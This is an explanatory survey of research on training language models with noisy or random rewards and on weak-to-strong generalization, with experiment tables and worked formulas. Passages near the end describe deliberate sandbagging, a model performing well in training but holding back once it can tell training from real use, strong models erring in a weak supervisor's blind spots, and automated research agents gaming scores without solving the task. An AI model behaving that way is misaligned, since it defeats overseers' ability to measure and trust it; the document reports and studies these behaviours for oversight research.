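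Lv and colleagues also tried open-ended requests for help, where reward models trained on people's judgments scored the replies. In head-to-head comparisons, a model trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4% over one trained with a 75%-accurate reward model, but 25% over one trained with a 65%-accurate reward model. The weakest reward model differed in more than accuracy, since its scores also varied less. A reward model's errors are also unlikely to be random.

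### Why some runs end lower

In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped the reward for each answer separately and trained five small models with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems each model solved after training. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

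| Model | Test | Clean rewards | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

At the same J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The largest loss, 30.7 points, came from Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1. The sign of J may predict whether a model will improve, but the magnitude of J is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model will lose because of the errors.

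Part of the gap between theory and experiment comes from limited training. In Rad and colleagues' theory, noisy and clean runs reach the same end point in the limit of unlimited training. Experimenters usually give both the same number of updates, so the noisy runs, which learn more slowly, finish with lower scores. More training would close this part of the gap.

More training would not help if the lower score comes from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty, but Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiments. With random errors, the reward difference in Li and Liu's formula for this kind of penalty averages J, so training can multiply the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), where β is the penalty's strength. Suppose a model starts out right half the time and β is 0.25. Training with a perfect verifier (J = 1) multiplies the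 odds by e⁴, which makes the model right 98% of the time, while a verifier with a J of 0.5 multiplies them by e², which makes it right 88% of the time. The figures differ for GRPO because it divides by σ, but El Mansouri and colleagues proved that noise lowers the end point there too. They also proved that the model still ends up better than it started, as long as J is positive.

They also proposed that developers who can estimate the verifier's error rates correct each reward by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by J. With 30% false positives and 20% false negatives, a reward of 1 becomes 1.4 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.6. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier, though the correction can't identify which verdicts were wrong. In the version of GRPO they used, subtracting the group mean cancels the false-positive term,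 so the correction just multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the reward's strength relative to the penalty.

The correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0% at a J of 0.7, which is higher than its score with clean rewards. It helped Qwen3-4B less, raising it from 24.9% to 31.6% at a J of 0.3, still far below the 52.2% from clean rewards. This suggests that the penalty was not the only problem. Another possible cause is that the main runs did not use clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of an answer. Gupta and Joshi point to a short test in which restoring clipping raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

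The rest of the variation seems to come from the models. Lv and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slow improvement. Even with clean rewards, the model was much weaker than the Qwen models, and PPO may have made this worse. In GRPO, flipping the rewards for a group of all-wrong answers changes nothing, because the rewards stay equal. PPO compares each reward with an estimate that doesn't account for the flip, so it makes all of those wrong answers more likely. These updates cancel on average, but for a model that is nearly always wrong they may outweigh the few useful ones.

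*Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers the more general explanation that models tolerate noisy rewards well on tasks they are already good at and poorly on others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports that Qwen models withstood bad rewards better than Llama models, although the errors in that study were systematic. But El Mansouri and colleagues found almost the reverse on MATH, where the Llama model's performance barely fell and that of the two Qwen models fell a great deal. A model's family therefore doesn't reliably predict how much noise it can tolerate, so a developer would have to measure this for the particular model, task and training setup.

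Noise that lowers a model's score may make the model less reliable without reducing the range of problems it can solve. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 40% of groups, the share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved on a single try peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% with clean rewards. The share it solved at least once in 16 tries was 89.4% in both cases.

### Rewards with no information

When rewards are assigned by coin flip, J is zero and the analysis predicts no systematic improvement. Rad and colleagues' gain of 0.6 points fits that prediction, but Plesner and colleagues' results seem not to. With rewards flipped in half of all groups, Qwen3 8B's best score averaged 59.9%, which was well below the 90.0% from clean rewards but 11 points above its starting score.

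However, the rewards in that experiment were not completely random. Answers without code in the required format received a penalty of −0.25, which Plesner and colleagues never flipped. The model could therefore still learn to format its answers, which would raise its score even if its programs were no better. Someone who saw only the score could easily have credited the improvement to random rewards.

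The 21.4-point gain that Shao and colleagues reported from random rewards is larger still, and J alone does not predict it.

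## How can a strong model outperform the weak supervisor that trained it?

When a small AI model labels training data for a larger one, its mistakes are systematic, so they don't cancel out as random ones can. Yet the larger model often becomes more accurate than the small one, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, studied the effect as a stand-in for a future problem. People may someday have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, for example by judging a million lines of code that they can't follow. Nobody can test this directly yet, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable system.

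### The original experiment

The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the small model's labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as a ceiling. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

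They summarized each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

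For the first set of tasks, the researchers turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a review. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

In chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. With the smallest supervisors it was close to zero, and for any given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. It helped to train in several small steps, with each model labeling puzzles for the next, somewhat larger one.

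Reward modeling gave the weakest results of the three tasks. The models learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using data from the training of ChatGPT. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. First training students to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Reward modeling is also the task closest to real oversight, where reward models stand in for human raters. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training will probably work poorly on models far more capable than people unless new methods supplement it.

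PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before fine-tuning, so a positive PGR doesn't show that the weak labels taught the student anything. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before fine-tuning. On language tasks, the largest models could often match fine-tuning on correct labels with only five correct examples in the prompt. The model already had much of the ability that PGR measures, and the weak labels only had to elicit it.

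### Letting the student disagree

If the student already knows more than its supervisor, it might help to let it overrule some of the labels. Burns and colleagues did this with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. In effect, it replaces each weak label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The supervisor's label is a probability between 0 and 1. The method rounds the student's own prediction to 0 or 1 and averages it with that label, giving the rounded prediction a weight of α. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. Because α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, the student first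 learns what the task is from the supervisor.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly lowered the scores of smaller students. The extra term doesn't depend on the truth, so it reinforces a confident mistake as readily as a confident right answer. It can help only when the student's prior is better than the labels. The method also used some outside knowledge, setting the cutoff for rounding so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited datasets the researchers had balanced themselves.

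### Mistakes that are costly to copy

Students improved on their supervisors even without the confidence loss, although ordinary training rewards them for matching every label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this by the additional error a student would incur by copying a mistake.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which the supervisor is a simple word-counting rule instead of a neural network. The rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if they tie. It would mislabel "It's incredible that anyone finished this film" but correctly label "This film is so horrible that I doubt anyone finished it." A student that represents reviews by their meaning will place these two close together and tend to answer them alike.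 If it copied the rule's mistake on the first, it would also get the second wrong. When the correctly labeled neighbors outnumber the mislabeled ones, the student therefore matches more of the rule's labels by answering correctly on all of them. The researchers call this pseudolabel correction.

Pseudolabel correction requires expansion, which means that mislabeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors. It also requires that the student usually give neighbors the same answer. A student that only counts words may give neighbors different answers. It can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing more.

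Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews, with a simple classifier built on a language model that represents text by its meaning. An expansion of 0.85 here means that if the student gets some share of the correctly labeled reviews right, at least 0.85 times that share of the mislabeled reviews are neighbors of the ones it got right. The student's error rates are the worst of five training runs.

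| True class | Rule's errors | Student's errors | Estimated expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 0.50 |

The student fixed most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the rule was less accurate and expansion was lower. Averaging the two classes would hide this difference, because the combined error rate fell from 22% to 19.5%. The student also learned to judge reviews that contained neither word, which the rule had never labeled. Its error rate on these was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

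If a supervisor mislabels a whole group of similar examples, as with the crossed 7s that annotators always label as 2s, the student sees no similar examples with correct labels that would lead it to a different answer.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived how much a student must gain under certain conditions. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. They also measure the student's misfit, which is the average squared difference that remains between its answers and the supervisor's after training. Their bound is

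student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

Suppose two questions look identical to the student, so it must give both the same answer. The correct answer to both is 5, but the supervisor answers 4 and 7. The student fits these answers best by answering 5.5. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and the misfit between student and supervisor is 1.5² = 2.25. The student's error is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student does better because it can't reproduce the gap between the supervisor's two answers, though it still copies the supervisor's tendency to answer half a point too high on average.

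The general proof is geometric. It treats each possible set of answers as a point, with squared error as squared distance. The sets of answers that the student can produce form a region, and training finds the point in that region closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the truth also lies in the region and that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. The line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving the student slightly toward the truth would also bring it closer to the supervisor, so it would not be at the closest point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the bound.

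In practice each of these assumptions may fail. The student may be unable to match the truth because its pretraining left out something the task needs. Charikar and colleagues then have to add a term proportional to the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could cancel most of the 0.12 gained above.

The region is convex if training adjusts only the network's last layer, but usually not if it adjusts every layer, because the average of two networks' answers may be something that no single network of that size can produce. Training also uses limited data, so it finds the closest point only approximately. The bound includes an error term for this, which shrinks inversely with the fourth root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data.

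Classifiers normally minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. KL divergence depends on which set comes first, and the paper's guarantee requires the opposite order from standard training. The paper also relaxes the convexity requirement by letting the student blend the outputs of many small classifiers, and about 100 were enough in its experiments.

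An overseer can't take a student's disagreement alone as a sign of improvement, because a student that ignores its supervisor also disagrees with it. The bound counts disagreement as improvement only if the student could learn the truth and training brought it as close to the supervisor as it could get. The bound also covers only average error, so a student can still get worse on some questions, as the one trained on film reviews did.

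A later theoretical paper, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), shows that the most accurate supervisor need not produce the best student, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. In the simplest case, suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.30, of which the student can represent 0.05, and a more accurate one has an error of 0.20, all of which the student can represent. The first yields a student with an error of 0.05, and the second yields a student with an error of 0.20.

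The gains can be large under ideal conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes simple two-layer networks in which the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error tenfold would cut the student's a hundredfold. It also identifies conditions under which the student does not improve. Most earlier theories gave the student some advantage, such as more capacity, stronger regularization (a penalty that favors simple solutions) or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with none of these advantages and attributes its improvement to the number of examples the supervisor labels.

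### How easy the mistakes are to copy

The students in the OpenAI experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

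Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to store them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. If so, their results depend on the kind of errors that small models make, and they ran several tests with other kinds.

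In one test, the supervisors were simple classifiers that used some of the internal features a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions. The students used all of the features, so they could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and they barely improved on their supervisors. Students trained on equally inaccurate labels, made by flipping correct ones at random, became much more accurate than the labels. When random flips were added to the labels of one of the original supervisors, the student recovered to about that supervisor's own accuracy, so training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

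They also gave students sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error, and PGR varied widely. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the students learned to copy them much faster than they copied a weak model's natural mistakes. When the errors were random, the students often kept getting more accurate throughout training.

The most extreme test added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, so the student could match the labels just by repeating it. Average PGR on language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

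Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their main results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Because future models will learn from so much human writing, they will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, and might imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than today's models imitate a smaller model's mistakes.

Their other main caveat is that the pretraining data may already have contained examples of the abilities they wanted to bring out. It almost certainly included science questions with good answers, for example, whereas human text contains no examples of abilities that no human has. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The stronger of two students reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of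 0.42. So the effect does not require a student that has seen the labels before, though the test still used a task people do easily, recognizing everyday objects.

The weaker student in that experiment reached 60.7% but had a higher PGR, 0.58, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. So a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model.

Human supervisors might also judge easy cases reliably but be unable to judge hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than before and sometimes slightly worse.

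### Replications and failures

The basic effect has held up outside OpenAI. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (adjustable weights) to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve.

Their attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. Relabeling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels did not consistently help. Dropping or replacing labels that conflicted with the student's internal features usually made things worse. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models this close in size, so this does not contradict the original result.

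EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Models trained on correct labels still often did better, but correct labels can also teach a model something new. A PGR below 1 therefore does not prove that weak supervision failed to bring out knowledge the student already had.

Weak supervision can also harm a strong model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training a strong model to directly imitate weaker ones lowers its performance toward theirs and damages general abilities it already had. The paper proposes measuring how a better small model differs from a worse one and applying that difference to the strong model, so that it learns the direction of improvement rather than the small models' level of skill.

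A growing number of methods try to decide which weak labels to trust. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model judges whether it needs the weak label. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns when to trust the supervisor. It describes the method as near-lossless, but warns that confident mistakes can derail training when the student is given data unlike its supervisor's training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors that have learned a misleading shortcut because some groups were rare in their data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, which again relies on the student's judgment being better than the supervisor's.

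### Blind spots

Higher average accuracy may be weak evidence of safety if the remaining errors fall where the supervisor can't see them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examined this in four settings, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. A strong model could appear to generalize beyond its supervisor and still fail systematically in the supervisor's blind spots. These failures correlated more with how widely the strong model's confidence varied than with its overall error, although the pattern reversed between some datasets. The study calls these failures deception, but its measure uses only the two models' confidence, so it cannot show that a model intended to mislead anyone.

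The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes a more worrying possibility that Yang and colleagues raised in 2024. When training rewards several goals at once, a strong model might get a higher reward on one goal by deliberately making mistakes on another that its weak supervisor can't assess.

There is some evidence that weak supervision can also counteract sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports on models that researchers had trained to hold back on mathematics, science and programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning, both with weak supervision, reliably restored their performance. According to a summary from MATS, a research training program, neither method was reliable alone, and success depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. A model that could tell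 them apart might perform well in training and hold back again afterward.

### AI agents take up the problem

The highest PGR figures come from AI agents that did the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the tools to propose methods, train models and share their findings. The supervisor and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, which is similar to the reward modeling that had produced poor results in 2023. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

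That figure partly reflects how the agents worked. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them select methods that happened to suit the test questions. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified those entries.

On new tasks, which are a fairer test, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging programs. The score for programs was about twice the best human-tuned result. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programs worse. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's own untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for programs.

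Several of the agents' methods lean on the student in this way. One of them, which scored 0.78 on the chat task, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines its label with the student's prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the combined probability for A is

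(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the new label still favors A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability for A drops to about 0.31 and the label switches to B. The student trains on the new labels, and the method then uses its improved predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again. When the supervisor is unreliable, the label depends almost entirely on what the student already believed.

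Wen and colleagues tried this method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people find helpful. It improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels, but the researchers had asked for them in only one simple way and suspect that a better way of asking would help. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested at this scale.

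As of late 2026, PGR can be close to 1 for a pair of small models on a task with an answer key, but the one reported trial at production scale showed no clear gain. Anthropic has since turned its automated researchers to alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it scores that work on public benchmarks. PGR would be hard to use for supervising a model that knows more than any person, because calculating the ceiling requires correct labels. EleutherAI's researchers argue similarly that even if the student generalizes in the right direction, someone has to verify this using a source of truth more reliable than the supervision that trained it.

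## What happened when models were rewarded at random?

Shao and colleagues trained a model with random rewards, which carried no information about the right answers, and separately with rewards given only for wrong answers. The model's score on a mathematics test rose sharply both times. Other researchers have since questioned how much of the rise was real and whether it happens reliably.

### Five ways to reward an answer

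Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. They used GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and the researchers used the resulting 1,024 rewards to update it eight times. The training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With these settings fixed, they compared five reward rules, each of which gave an answer a reward of 1 or 0.

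The correct-answer rule was ordinary RLVR, which rewards answers that match an answer key. For the majority-vote rule, the untrained model answered every question 64 times, and its most common answer became the label, right or wrong. The format rule rewarded any response that put something inside the box where the prompt asked for the final answer. The coin-flip rule gave a reward at random half the time, regardless of the answer.

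The wrong-answer rule had to use wrong answers that the model actually gives, because an answer it never gives would never be rewarded. Shao and colleagues started from the majority-vote labels, kept only the questions where the label was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched it. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and in 64 attempts the model answers 10 thirty times, 12 twenty times and other numbers fourteen times. The label is then 10, so during training an answer of 10 is rewarded and any other answer, including 12, is not. If the model had answered 12 most often, the question would have been dropped.

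So this rule rewarded only some wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) borrows the rule and distinguishes it from an inverted reward, which gives 1 to any incorrect answer. The rule also limited the training data to questions that the model got right less than half the time.

### The scores

Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. The table shows its score halfway through training and at the end.

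| Reward rule | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Coin flip | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This doesn't show that three quarters of the gain from correct rewards had the same cause, since two runs can reach similar scores in different ways.

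The result from rewarding wrong answers is harder to reconcile with the theory of noisy rewards. This rule never rewards a right answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one, so its J is negative. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, a J of just −0.1 destroyed nearly all of a model's ability. But their equation treats each question separately, so it predicts only that the model will get worse at the training questions, most of which it was already getting wrong. It doesn't predict performance on other questions.

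The ranking of the rules depends on when training stops. At step 150 the format rule was more than six points ahead of the coin flip, and at step 300 it was more than seven points behind. The figures also changed between releases. The gains first announced in May 2025 were 15.8 points for coin flips, 19.8 for format and 24.6 for correct answers, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by Lambert, who worked on the study. The figures in the table come from the first full version of the paper, in June 2025, and the abstract of the February 2026 revision repeats the gains for coin flips and correct answers. Shifts of five or six points are too small to undermine the main result, but they are a reason not to read much into the differences between the rules.

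Scores also rose on AMC, another set of competition problems. The June 2025 text lists exactly the same gains on AMC as on MATH-500 for the format, wrong-answer and coin-flip rewards, which is probably a copying mistake.

### Changing the odds of the coin

Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities other than 0.5. At 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, the score fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0, it did not change, because every answer earned the same reward.

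Even with a reward probability of 0.001, the model still receives sizable updates, in directions unrelated to whether its answers are right. A round of 1,024 answers produces about one reward, so the model learns from only about one question in 64. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the rewarded answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, however rare rewards are overall.

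Shao and colleagues point out that coin-flip rewards can't work simply because most of the model's answers are right. When most answers are right, a coin flip rewards mostly right answers, but most of the answers it leaves unrewarded are also right, and GRPO makes those less likely.

### Other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the training with the same rewards on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two versions of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

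The general-purpose Qwen models improved clearly with every rule except the coin flip, including the wrong-answer rule. Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards nearly always failed. Both OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with them and improved significantly only with correct rewards. The Llama models gained little or got worse, although Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did benefit from the more informative rewards.

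Model size also seemed to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the main model, began to benefit from random rewards only after about 100 steps, and gained just 4.9 points on AMC. Models that had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment barely improved under almost any reward rule. For the Qwen models in that group, even correct rewards made little difference.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a standard choice for testing new training methods at the time. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need very little supervision. One of them, which trains on a single correctly labeled problem, raised that model's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, close to the gain from a full answer key. On other model families, both methods often produced no improvement. A researcher who tested them only on Qwen could not have told a useful training signal from a random one.

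### Questions the model could not have seen

AIME is a harder competition with 30 questions in each test set. Shao and colleagues used the 2024 and 2025 sets and averaged the score over eight attempts at each question. On AIME 2024, rewarding correct answers added 15.3 points. Rewarding answers that followed the format rule added 10.3, while rewarding wrong answers and rewarding by coin flip each added 10.2.

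The 2025 questions appeared after the models' release, so they could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards did clearly better on these questions, while the other rules changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may not be meaningful. So the spurious rewards had at most a small effect on the new questions.

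Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 questions were further from what the model had learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards had less to bring out. Contamination of the older tests would produce the same pattern.

### A page of Latin does nearly as well

The starting score of 49.4% depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts, one of which put meaningless placeholder text ("lorem ipsum") before the question. The table shows how many answers the grading program could read and how many were correct.

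| Prompt | Readable (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 78.9 | 49.4 |
| A short "Math Problem:" label | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| Long, detailed instructions on format | 93.1 | 61.6 |
| A request to reason step by step, after the question | 85.4 | 63.2 |
| Placeholder Latin | 84.1 | 68.8 |

The nonsense Latin prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* asks whether this is "a feature or a bug". Other randomly chosen prompts did not always help, so this result was partly luck.

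Better formatting explains only a small part of the difference. Assuming unreadable answers were marked wrong, the model got about 63% of its readable answers right with the default prompt and about 82% with the Latin. If the Latin had only made more answers readable, the score would have risen by about three points instead of 19.

The choice of prompt affects how much training appears to help. Compared with the best untrained score, 68.8%, the final score was 9.7 points higher with correct rewards, 2.0 points higher with coin flips and 5.6 points lower with the format rule. The 2.0-point difference is ten questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. These comparisons are rough, because the trained models took the test with the default prompt and might also have done better with another one. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the training with other prompts, runs that used the default,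 the short label and the step-by-step request ended at similar scores, so starting from a better prompt left less to gain.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism more broadly. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and concluded that most had understated how good the models were before training. Other groups had measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the original model had in a careful evaluation. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat changes that require no training, such as a clearer prompt, a few worked examples or a better way of extracting the answer.

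The gain could still be real despite a higher starting score elsewhere, since a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. The fair test is to evaluate the model before and after training in the same improved setup. Still, much of the 21.4-point gain looks like recovery from a poor starting point. Shao and colleagues have become more cautious, warning in the 2026 abstract that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

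### Does the gain replicate?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues dispute that random rewards reliably help. In their 2025 post *Heuristics considered harmful*, they note that a coin flip rewards every way of answering equally on average. An algorithm that faithfully follows the expected reward should therefore leave the score unchanged, apart from random drift that averages out over repeated runs.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, are designed to follow the expected reward closely. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers' rewards and makes no further adjustment. The other two, PPO and GRPO, add practical shortcuts, such as clipping, that can push the model in a direction that doesn't follow from the rewards.

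RLOO and REBEL left the score flat with random rewards, though they raised it with correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably even when the rewards were random, but not always for the better. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another that differed only in its random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

Oertell and colleagues then tested the algorithms without a language model, on a choice between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm without the shortcuts, did not come to favor either option. GRPO drifted toward whichever option had been more likely at the start. This fits Shao and colleagues' view that GRPO can amplify a model's existing tendencies, so the two teams disagree less about the mechanism than about whether it reliably improves the model.

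The failure to reproduce a steady gain is not decisive, because the two teams trained differently. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, list the differences:

| Setting | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |

Oertell and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what the model can handle. Their training steps were large enough for correct rewards to raise the score, but they may have been too small or too few to reveal a slight bias in the algorithm. Correct rewards push the model in the same direction every time, so their effect adds up even when each step is small.

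Chen and colleagues ran repeated trials with the same training data, learning rate and batch size as Shao and colleagues. Random rewards often improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they switched clipping off, but the score could fall when clipping was on. Shao and colleagues had instead found consistent gains across several seeds with clipping and no average gain without it, although a few runs without it did very well by chance. The prompts may also have differed. Chen and colleagues say that Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to box the final answer, but the June 2025 paper includes that instruction in its default prompt.

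The split between Qwen and other families was also less clear in these trials. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 when the updates became unstable. It also improved with clipping on. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, made steady early gains when it trained on past AIME questions.

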